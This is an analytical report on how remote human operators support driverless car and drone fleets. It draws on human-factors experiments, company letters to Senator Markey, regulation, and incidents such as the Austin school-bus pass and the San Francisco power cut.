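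An operator who spends two minutes helping one car has to catch up on all the others afterward. St. John and Smallman divide this recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, remembering the task, finding out what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. A note left on the screen can help the operator remember what they were doing, but it doesn't show that another car has since pulled over.

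Changes are difficult to find without help, even when people are watching. In the experiment with 50 aircraft, people who had only the map missed 30% of significant changes during normal monitoring and up to 48% of those that happened while the screen was blank.

People with the plain replay, which could show two minutes of traffic in six seconds, reported only half of the changes that had occurred during interruptions. Changes were as hard to spot in the replay as in real time, and watching it took time. People still used it about 30 times per scenario, with no decline over the three scenarios, so a company that chose its displays by asking operators what they liked might well choose a replay button.

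*Assisting interruption recovery in supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes two replay aids for people supervising several drones. The aids used a separate display with a replay window and a timeline of events, and one version let the operator control an animation of past events. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, developed a timeline with bookmarked events for commanders overseeing teams of drone operators. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, tested an interactive timeline for the same kind of job. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, people who had the interactive timeline recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately.

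That result fits the success of the change log, since a timeline also lets a person go straight to an event without watching everything before it. However, the participants were supervising a team, and a commander whose operators are looking after the drones can safely lose track of events for longer than someone monitoring the drones alone.

A short timeline might also help remote assistance agents when they connect to a car. If a lorry is blocking the car and the timeline shows that its driver walked away two minutes earlier, the agent would know that waiting is pointless. This would work only if the car's software had detected the driver.

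### Sound and touch

An operator looking at one car can still hear an alarm for another. But a simple alarm doesn't identify the vehicle, and several of Scania's participants missed alerts even though each one came with a sound. St. John and Smallman describe a different approach by Watson and Sanderson, who turned data about an anaesthetised patient into continuous background sound that listeners could check for significant changes while doing other work. This would be harder with a fleet, because the operator would have to tell the sounds of different cars apart.

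Vibration can also convey direction. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They watched four camera views, wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors with the screens off, or used the camera views and vest together. The position of the vibration on the body indicated where each hazard was coming from. For the drone, vibrations on the front of the vest also showed whether the hazard was above or below.

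After each trial, participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards and rated their awareness with SART.

| Average self-rated awareness | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Overall, ratings were significantly higher with the vest than with the cameras alone. Workload did not differ significantly, but the experiment had a low chance of detecting a difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness.

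This conclusion goes too far, because the researchers compared the displays by participants' ratings and did not test whether people identified the hazards more accurately with the vest. People whose screens are off have little way of knowing what they have missed. With the drone, lower ratings of demand, which raise a SART score, account for about 59% of the vest's advantage over the cameras, and higher ratings of understanding account for most of the rest. Feeling up to three vibrations was probably easier than searching four camera views, but that doesn't mean participants knew more about what was happening. Only the combination of cameras and vest produced significantly higher ratings of understanding than the cameras alone.

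The simulation also supplied the vest with the correct position of every hazard, which a real vehicle's sensors could not always do.

Wang and colleagues cite other research that gives better reason to try vibration in a control room. One meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, found that adding touch cues to a visual display improved performance most when workload was high. Another found that vibration worked better than visual signals for asking people to take over driving while they were doing visually demanding tasks. The vest was tested with only one vehicle at a time, and its vibrations showed the direction of a hazard. An operator with 20 cars would first need to know which car was in danger, and would have to learn a vibration code that identified the car or look at the screen.

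## Robotaxi and drone fleets in service

Researchers describe in detail the displays they test, but companies with driverless fleets publish little about how their operators work. Much of the public information in the United States comes from an inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), which asked companies in February 2026 how often operators intervene, how many vehicles each operator covers and whether they ever drive remotely. Seven companies replied, and the office published their letters together, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks. The letters are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how the work is organised than of how well operators do it.

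### A request from a Waymo car

A Waymo car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently continue without it. Software passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is in the car or whether the interior is clean. Others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle.

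The car's own system keeps making decisions while it waits for an agent's answer. According to Waymo's letter, it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered, so a request may end while the agent is still studying the street. Otherwise, the agent sends an answer or a suggested path and returns to a pool to await the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet. On average, the car gets its answer within "a matter of seconds", including the network delay.

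The car can use the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In an example from the letter, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

Waymo's letter contains little about the agent's screen. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its operators can see what the car's system detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do. A car from Motional, which Hyundai backs, sends its operator some context and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. Motional's operators cannot access cameras or microphones inside the cabin, so they might see from an outside camera that a passenger has reached the door but would struggle to tell whether everyone had got in. The Coventry participants called for help needlessly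 when they lacked this information.

An answer within seconds seems very fast compared with the 43 seconds that DLR's participants took to resolve a request, but the questions are probably easier on average. An agent needs to understand the street to send a car into the oncoming lane, but not to confirm that a seat is empty. An average that includes both kinds of request is little evidence of how long agents spend on the hard ones, or whether they spend long enough.

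Waymo sends the most complex cases to its Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States who respond to collisions, talk to riders and the police, and arrange towing.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Waymo had previously kept such numbers confidential. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reported in December that the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. The number of cars per agent in December can't be reliably calculated from the February staffing figure, because Waymo adjusts its staffing as the rate of requests changes.

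Waymo's agents do not monitor cars, and an agent who accepts a request deals only with that car. The ratio of about 43 cars per agent is the total of 3,000 cars divided by 70 agents. The cars include any that were parked, charging or under repair, and the agents include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend much longer on a collision than other agents spend on a blocked lane.

Waymo's fleet drove just over four million miles a week, which allows a rough estimate of how many cars were on the road at once. If the cars averaged 20 mph while in service, about 1,190 would have been in service at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. At 15 mph, there would have been 23 per agent. Both speeds are assumptions, and more cars would have been in service at the busiest hour.

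The same figures show how little help the agents could have given. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Over four million miles, that is 10.6 seconds per mile, even if the agents never paused. A car at 20 mph takes three minutes to cover a mile, so agents could have attended to at most about 6% of the driving. This is strong evidence that people were not driving the cars remotely.

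Waymo's ratio of remote assistance agents to cars is consistent with a wide range of rates at which the cars might ask for help. A commentary in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that the ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. But 70 agents could give about one answer per mile driven if each answer took ten seconds of an agent's time, or one every 11 miles if it took two minutes. The cars could have sent many more requests than this, because most requests never need an answer. The true rate may also be far lower.

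### What operators at the other companies may do

| Company | What operators can do | Where they work | Reported one-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice to trucks | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, tell a car to move or stop | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
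| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car slightly, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 |

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose operators drive cars remotely in service. Its letter says they do this only after every other kind of intervention has failed. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. The software also checks the quality of the connection before it accepts a command. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for staff or the emergency services to reach it.

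An operator who drives a Tesla past a parked lorry, instead of suggesting a path, also has to judge the gap from video. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relies on the website Electrek, counts five collisions in Tesla's reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in which a remote operator had taken control. The four with a reported speed happened at 0.4 to 9 mph. Low speed makes a mistake less dangerous but doesn't make the gap easier to see. Walford's *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* (2026) lists one of Tesla's filings under the formal classification of remote operator collision. Tesla does not publish how often operators take control, so it is unclear whether five is a high number.

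Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not consider this remote driving, and when it wrote to Markey, it had used the tool only in training. BSI's definition of remote driving includes steering and accelerating from a distance, so the tool at least comes close to meeting it. *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway operations in November 2026 after a ban in California. The restriction leaves fewer places where an agent might need the tool.

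The companies also use "monitor" differently. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. Zoox says its team monitors the robotaxis, but operators are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. Waymo rejects the word. These descriptions leave it unclear who would notice if a car failed to request help when it should have. A Tesla passenger can call an operator, but an empty car has no one on board to report a problem.

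Zoox comes closest to explaining how it sets its ratio of cars to operators. It tracks how busy operators are in real time, and if they have too much to do, it brings in more operators, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The ratio therefore varies with the workload, which makes more sense than a fixed ratio when the rate of requests can change within an hour.

### What the delay figures measure

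Markey asked how long a car waits before a person starts handling its request, and how long the car then takes to carry out an instruction. Most of the figures he received cover only the time data takes to cross the network in one direction, which is much shorter. Only Waymo gave a rough figure for the whole exchange.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, treats the network delays as a serious danger. Average delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would be dangerous in remote assistance. The review by Mutzenich and colleagues gives 50 milliseconds as the maximum delay for useful interaction, half the shortest average, so these connections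 would be poor for driving at normal speeds.

The delay matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure. If Tesla's delays were like Motional's, an operator would see the street 300 milliseconds late, and a command would take another 80 milliseconds to reach the car. At 10 mph, the car would travel 1.7 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. Tesla's speed limit therefore reduces the distance travelled during the delay as well as the force of a collision.

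When agents give advice, the human part of the exchange takes far longer than the network delay. Waymo's agents abroad have 100 milliseconds more delay in each direction than those in the United States, which adds a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. Markey's office argues that this difference undermines Waymo's claim that the network route matters more than physical distance. But Waymo also reports the same delay at its two US centres, which are over 1,000 miles apart. Neither comparison measures whether agents understand what they see.

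The report also argues that milliseconds count when a car "suddenly finds itself in a dangerous situation" and needs guidance. But an operator who had only just connected would be too late to help, even with no network delay. The companies say their cars handle such dangers alone and find a safe place to stop if they lose their connection. Delay is more likely to matter when an operator approves a manoeuvre just as the scene changes. All seven companies say the car would refuse advice that had become unsafe. Markey's office doubts this, because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

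Waymo is also the only one of the seven with operators outside the United States. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them in American road rules, but Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving test. The concern is reasonable where an answer depends on a local rule, since an agent could see the scene perfectly and still misunderstand what the law requires. A US licence would only partly address this, because it shows that someone once passed a test, usually in one state, while agents answer requests from several.

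### Why the companies won't say how often operators help

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its operators intervene. Several gave commercial reasons. Waymo argued that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro added that details could compromise security and privacy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.

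May Mobility and Waymo also argue that the number of help requests would mislead people. May Mobility points out that its technology changes quickly and that companies have no standard way of counting requests. Waymo says the raw number is irrelevant to how well its driving system performs, because cars request help even when they could proceed, and then usually resolve the situation without it.

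The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that the public needs the figure to judge how autonomous the cars are, especially when companies make bold claims about their safety. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) asks instead whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. By that standard, a high rate of requests isn't necessarily bad, because a cautious car that often requests help and gets good answers may be safer than one that rarely requests it. Koopman's earlier warning that pressure to reduce requests could harm safety is also a reason not to publish the rate by itself.

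The companies are right that a single number could mislead, but they could avoid this by publishing several. Markey originally asked separately for the number of sessions and the share that changed the car's plan. A fuller account would give the number of requests per thousand miles, the share that an agent answered, the share of answers that the car rejected, and the share of answers that turned out to be wrong. The commercial objection is stronger for detailed figures by city or type of situation than for yearly totals. In its letter, Waymo lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information it must keep confidential, although the letter contains both numbers needed to calculate the ratio for the whole fleet.

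Markey's letter to Waymo cites a former remote operator who told Reuters in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The simplest explanation is that most of the operator's interventions did not count as disengagements under California's reporting rules. If so, Goodall's estimate of how many operators the country would need could be much too low, because it used disengagements in place of requests.

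Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, and attributes the fall to better driving software. But the percentages alone don't show whether the number of obstacle cases fell. Suppose 90 of 100 interactions in 2022 involved such obstacles. The share would fall to 6% if obstacle cases dropped to fewer than one while the other ten interactions stayed the same, or if obstacle cases stayed at 90 while total interactions rose to 1,500. The first possibility is much closer to Motional's explanation.

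### How companies train and check their operators

Motional trains new operators for about 60 days, in classrooms, on a closed course and under supervision. May Mobility starts trainees on simulations, then moves them to live vehicles, first on private roads and then on public ones. Waymo's trainees practise on recordings of real events, which should help them form mental models of how the cars usually behave. They must pass a test for each type of request, and all agents recertify every six months. Zoox provides extra training when it changes its tools or expands its service area.

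Waymo measures whether its agents' answers on the job are correct and how long they take. Motional records how long operators take to connect to a car and resolve its request, and whether they succeed. Tesla's team leads audit randomly selected cases and take operators off live work for coaching if the audit shows a gap in their knowledge. These measures are sensible for remote assistance, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the operator understood the scene, and measuring speed could encourage operators to approve plans without checking them.

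Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme in 2025. The auditors visited a centre for several days, examined training and checked whether the work was remote assistance or remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo followed AVSC's best practice for the industry. This kind of audit provides useful evidence about procedures, but it does not test what agents know when they answer.

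None of the seven letters describes such a test, although the companies already have much of the material for one. May Mobility records its operators' screens throughout each shift and turns poorly handled cases into simulations. Aurora records a session from the moment an operator opens the software. Researchers could replay these recordings to other operators, pause them just before the original operator answered, and ask why the vehicle had stopped and what it would do next. This would be a freeze-probe test with real traffic that doesn't interrupt operators at work.

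Working hours differ between companies. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's work for seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes and half an hour for lunch. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts and lets tired agents log out at any time, after which the software reassigns their work. Most of the experiments on operators' awareness lasted less than two hours, so they give little indication of how someone performs near the end of a quiet 12-hour night shift.

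### Drones

US law usually limits drone pilots, but not robotaxi operators, to one vehicle at a time. Part 107, the ordinary rule for small drones, sets this limit, and exceeding it requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Companies that want one person to cover a fleet therefore have to persuade the FAA that their system can support that arrangement.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal relies on highly automated drones and replaces the traditional pilot with a flight coordinator, who oversees flights without needing to steer by hand. A delivery company with a basic permit could have up to 100 active drones. That limit applies to the company's whole fleet and does not establish how many drones one coordinator can follow.

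Approval for one kind of flight is also weak evidence for approving another, even if the drones are equally reliable. Wing's delivery pilots dealt mainly with weather and other aircraft, while inspection pilots may have to find out why a particular drone has stopped.

### Ratios and duties in law

China is the clearest example of a country that has regulated the ratio of vehicles to remote operators. In 2023, its transport ministry issued guidance requiring at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Human Progress attributes the requirement to concern about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and reports that the rule has since been loosened. The limit of three is well below the five to seven cars that suited the Coventry participants. For officers who only answer requests, any fixed ratio would be too strict for some fleets and too lax for others.

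Germany's Road Traffic Act assigns duties to a "technical supervisor" but sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles. When a vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that it may not carry out alone, the supervisor must assess it, and may approve it only if the vehicle's data are sufficient to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving system when the vehicle signals the need, and contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle puts itself into a safe state. The condition about data is central to remote assistance because it means that an operator who cannot understand the scene should not approve the manoeuvre. It also makes the quality of the display a legal matter, although the law can't ensure that the supervisor notices what the display leaves out.

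California has concentrated on reporting and enforcement. It adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, which the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies have to report more about collisions and disclose their vehicles' mileage. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates, when public safety requires it. It could use this power to shrink a fleet whose remote operators could not keep up with their workload, without setting an operator-to-vehicle ratio for every company.

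Some of California's rules affect operators directly. Zoox trains its operators to meet the state's regulatory requirements, and Nuro says the department reviews its California-based operators and adds them to the company's permits. According to Digital Policy Alert, companies have also had to maintain dedicated emergency-response arrangements since 1 July 2026. Mileage reports will make it easier to compare collision rates, but comparing how much help the cars need would also require a count of their requests for help.

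No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States. After his inquiry, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill that would create standard procedures for driverless vehicles that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures, according to Maxwell's (2026) *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*.

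## Incidents in which remote operators were wrong or late

Robotaxi companies don't publish how often their remote operators give wrong or late answers. The public usually learns of a mistake only when someone outside the company has evidence of it, such as video from a school bus or a complaint from a fire department. Two Waymo cases from the winter of 2025–26 have official accounts detailed enough to examine closely.

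### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side to halt other traffic. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

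An empty Waymo car coming toward the school bus stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the left westbound lane. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a collision.

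The video and the exchange of messages show that the answer was wrong, but not why. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent saw, so it is unclear which cameras were on the screen, how sharp the picture was and whether the agent could look back at an earlier moment. It also doesn't give the time between the question and the answer, or the number of requests the agent had already handled that morning.

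The NTSB had not determined a cause when the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), and the agency's account was still preliminary in September 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the likely length of the investigation at 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24. A final report is therefore unlikely before 2027.

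### Possible reasons for the wrong answer

A slow connection is the least likely explanation for the agent's error, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether one gave the agent outdated information. Waymo's usual network delay is a fraction of a second, and the bus was signalling both when the car stopped and when it drove on, so even a picture several seconds old would have shown the stop arms. A frozen or blurred picture could have misled the agent, but that is a problem with image quality rather than delay.

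Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work abroad, and this one was in Michigan, so the licence is probably irrelevant too. Inadequate training is harder to rule out. The agent was asked what was in the picture, and knowing Texas traffic law doesn't help anyone see a flashing light. But the agent may instead have answered whether the car had to wait, and wrongly assumed that oncoming traffic could continue on such a wide street. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request, so a complete lack of training is unlikely, but a trained agent could still make this mistake.

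The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. It is also unclear whether the agent could answer "I can't tell". An agent who is unsure should keep the car where it is, because a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing. A choice between yes and no doesn't encourage that caution.

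Other drivers may also have misled the agent. People expect traffic to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, so a car driving past suggests that the lights are off. The timing fits this explanation, since the fourth vehicle to pass the bus did so just before the agent answered. However, nobody has established that the agent saw it, and the first three may have passed before the agent connected. Those three also used the lane between the bus and the Waymo car, where they could have briefly blocked the view of the stop arms.

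The question's wording and the passing traffic fit the published facts better than delay or the licence does, but that is weak evidence that either caused the error. The agent may also have understood the scene and selected the wrong answer by accident. A recording of the agent's screen, if Waymo kept one, would settle much of this.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Markey's office also asks why the car followed the answer, even though the companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB has not explained why, but a likely reason is that the agent supplied a fact instead of a route.

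A car's sensors can detect a cyclist who is about to enter a path that an agent has suggested. In Austin, however, the system requested help with the bus's signals, presumably because it couldn't identify them reliably, so it had little basis for overruling the agent's reply that they were off. The car could also pass the bus without hitting anything, so working collision avoidance wouldn't necessarily prevent the violation. When Waymo reported earlier school-bus violations to the US road safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it stressed that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions had remained fully functional.

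The companies' assurance may therefore be sound when a remote agent suggests a dangerous path, but much weaker when the agent gives the car a wrong fact. As a safeguard, the car could stay stopped and send the question to a second agent if its own cameras still detected a possible stop arm. This would cause some delay at buses whose signals really were off.

### The San Francisco power cut

The agent in Austin answered one question incorrectly, whereas in San Francisco three weeks earlier, too many cars needed answers at once.

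On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes, however, a car first asks an agent to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission an account of the day, and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) published text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive. Together they give this sequence:

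| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own depots have lost power. |
| 16:00 | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. |
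| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 20:24 | The chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear, and that they had been since before 19:00. |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself afterward. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car manually in the rest.

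The account from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) is harsher. It counts at least 63 retrievals, which matches the remaining 4%, and says that at least three cars hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation itself. SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

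Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include stops for ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that only a review of each stop could show whether the car needed an agent. The total therefore does not measure how often agents answered late. The company did not say how many cars were waiting for confirmation or how long they waited. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

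### Was the control room too small?

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the power cut, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. It attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests. A basic queue model leaves out such surges.

The timing matters because, by a rough calculation, the day's total work was manageable. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, and each had taken an agent a minute, the work would have taken about 117 hours. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty two months later, and a team of that size could have done it in an hour and 40 minutes, or about 15% of the eleven hours from noon to 23:00. However, the agents were also serving other cities, and only some may have held the certificate for this type of request.

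Even if all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, 70 agents giving one-minute answers would have cleared the queue in 12 minutes, but the ambulance waited 40. Either far fewer agents were available, answers took much longer than a minute, or the car blocking the ambulance needed something other than an answer. Waymo's published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The surge also affected the telephone line that emergency crews use to reach Waymo. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department describes 31 calls to that line and long waits on hold, and one wait lasted 53 minutes. While on hold, a firefighter next to a stalled car could not tell the people able to move it what was wrong.

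An agent can correctly confirm that one junction is safe to cross without learning that the signals at dozens of others are dark. Somebody has to look at the requests together to see the common cause. Waymo says it suspended the service nearly an hour after the surge in requests, although it had known about the power cut since the afternoon. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests.

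Missy Cummings, who led the drone research on wait time, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo has hired extra people for surges, but its representative at the city hearing could not say how many. More staff would help in a moderate surge, but in a sudden one that affects every car, a company would need nearly as many agents as cars to avoid any wait. Reducing the number of requests is therefore more practical.

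That remedy has a drawback too. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and now wants its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". Requesting fewer confirmations will reduce waiting, but it will also give agents fewer chances to correct a car that misjudges a junction. The new marking also applies only to power cuts. Koopman told the same newspaper that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake, when cars might send requests about rubble, fallen wires and closed bridges all at once. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that its rulemaking needed to address, which is hard to accept given the blocked ambulance.

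### When no one asked an agent

In other incidents, the car apparently did not request help from a remote agent. The clearest official account again concerns school buses. In September 2025, Waymo deployed software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software determined that they were in the bus's way and needed to make room. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault between 25 September and 14 November. Its recall report attributes the decision to the driving system and mentions no request to an agent.

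By 17 November, Waymo had updated every affected car so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over waiting for its signals. The car in Austin stopped and waited in January, which is consistent with the update working as intended. But the new rule applies only if the system treats the signals as on, and the agent's "No" would have removed the reason to wait. If so, the update had replaced a software fault with a dependence on the agent's answer.

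It is unclear how many other cases followed this pattern. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the causes of the incidents in November 2026, after finding that most had happened since the update. If the regulator publishes how many of the incidents involved a remote agent, that would be the first evidence of whether the Austin error was rare. Waymo says its cars have received no school-bus citations since March.

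Better requests to remote agents could not have prevented a collision in Santa Monica, California, because an agent answering one would have been too late. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two stationary vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the remote agent acting only after the impact, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

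Waymo's cars have also driven into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's (2026) notice about a June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles describes software that may let a car enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed". In November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Neither account mentions whether the cars sent requests to remote operators. Like the car that mistakes a parked lorry for a queue, a car that keeps driving at speed has probably not recognised that anything is wrong, so it would have no reason to send one.

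### Wrong, late or never asked

The incidents fall into three groups, with different degrees of certainty.

| Incident | Type of failure | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | Wrong answer, probably from a wrong understanding | Whether the agent misread the scene or selected the wrong reply |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Late answers | How many were late, and by how long |
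| School buses, autumn 2025 | No one asked, on Waymo's account | How many later violations involved an agent |
| Santa Monica collision, January 2026 | No one asked, and no time to ask | Why the car did not avoid the girl |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Probably no one asked | Whether any car sent a request |

The five reported Tesla collisions with a remote operator in control don't fit in the table, because no one can tell from a list of speeds what the operators saw or believed. A driver can also misjudge a gap without misunderstanding the vehicle.

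The Austin error is the only one of these five cases that can be blamed on an agent. In San Francisco, each agent may have answered every request correctly and as fast as possible. Where a car sent no request, no agent gave an answer. A company that counted only its agents' wrong answers would record just one of the five cases as a failure.

### What the missing successes would change

A single wrong answer isn't enough to judge how reliable the agents are, because the incident report would be the same however many other questions they answered correctly. If agents answered 1,000 questions about buses whose signals were on in the month of the Austin case, and got one wrong, their error rate would be 0.1%. If they answered only 20 and got one wrong, it would be 5%, and Waymo would have good reason to stop relying on them for this question.

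Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. That figure doesn't show how often remote agents answer correctly, because it counts encounters rather than requests to agents. It also includes buses whose signals were off, and an agent who always answered "No" would be right about all of those buses. To judge the agents, an investigator would need the number of questions about buses that were signalling and the share that agents wrongly answered "No". The share of questions about other buses that agents wrongly answered "Yes" would show how often they delayed a car needlessly.

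The number of recorded errors is uncertain too. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that catch passing vehicles, while the reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus. In a city without such cameras, an agent could give the same wrong answer without anyone outside the company knowing. NHTSA has counted the incidents, but its filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

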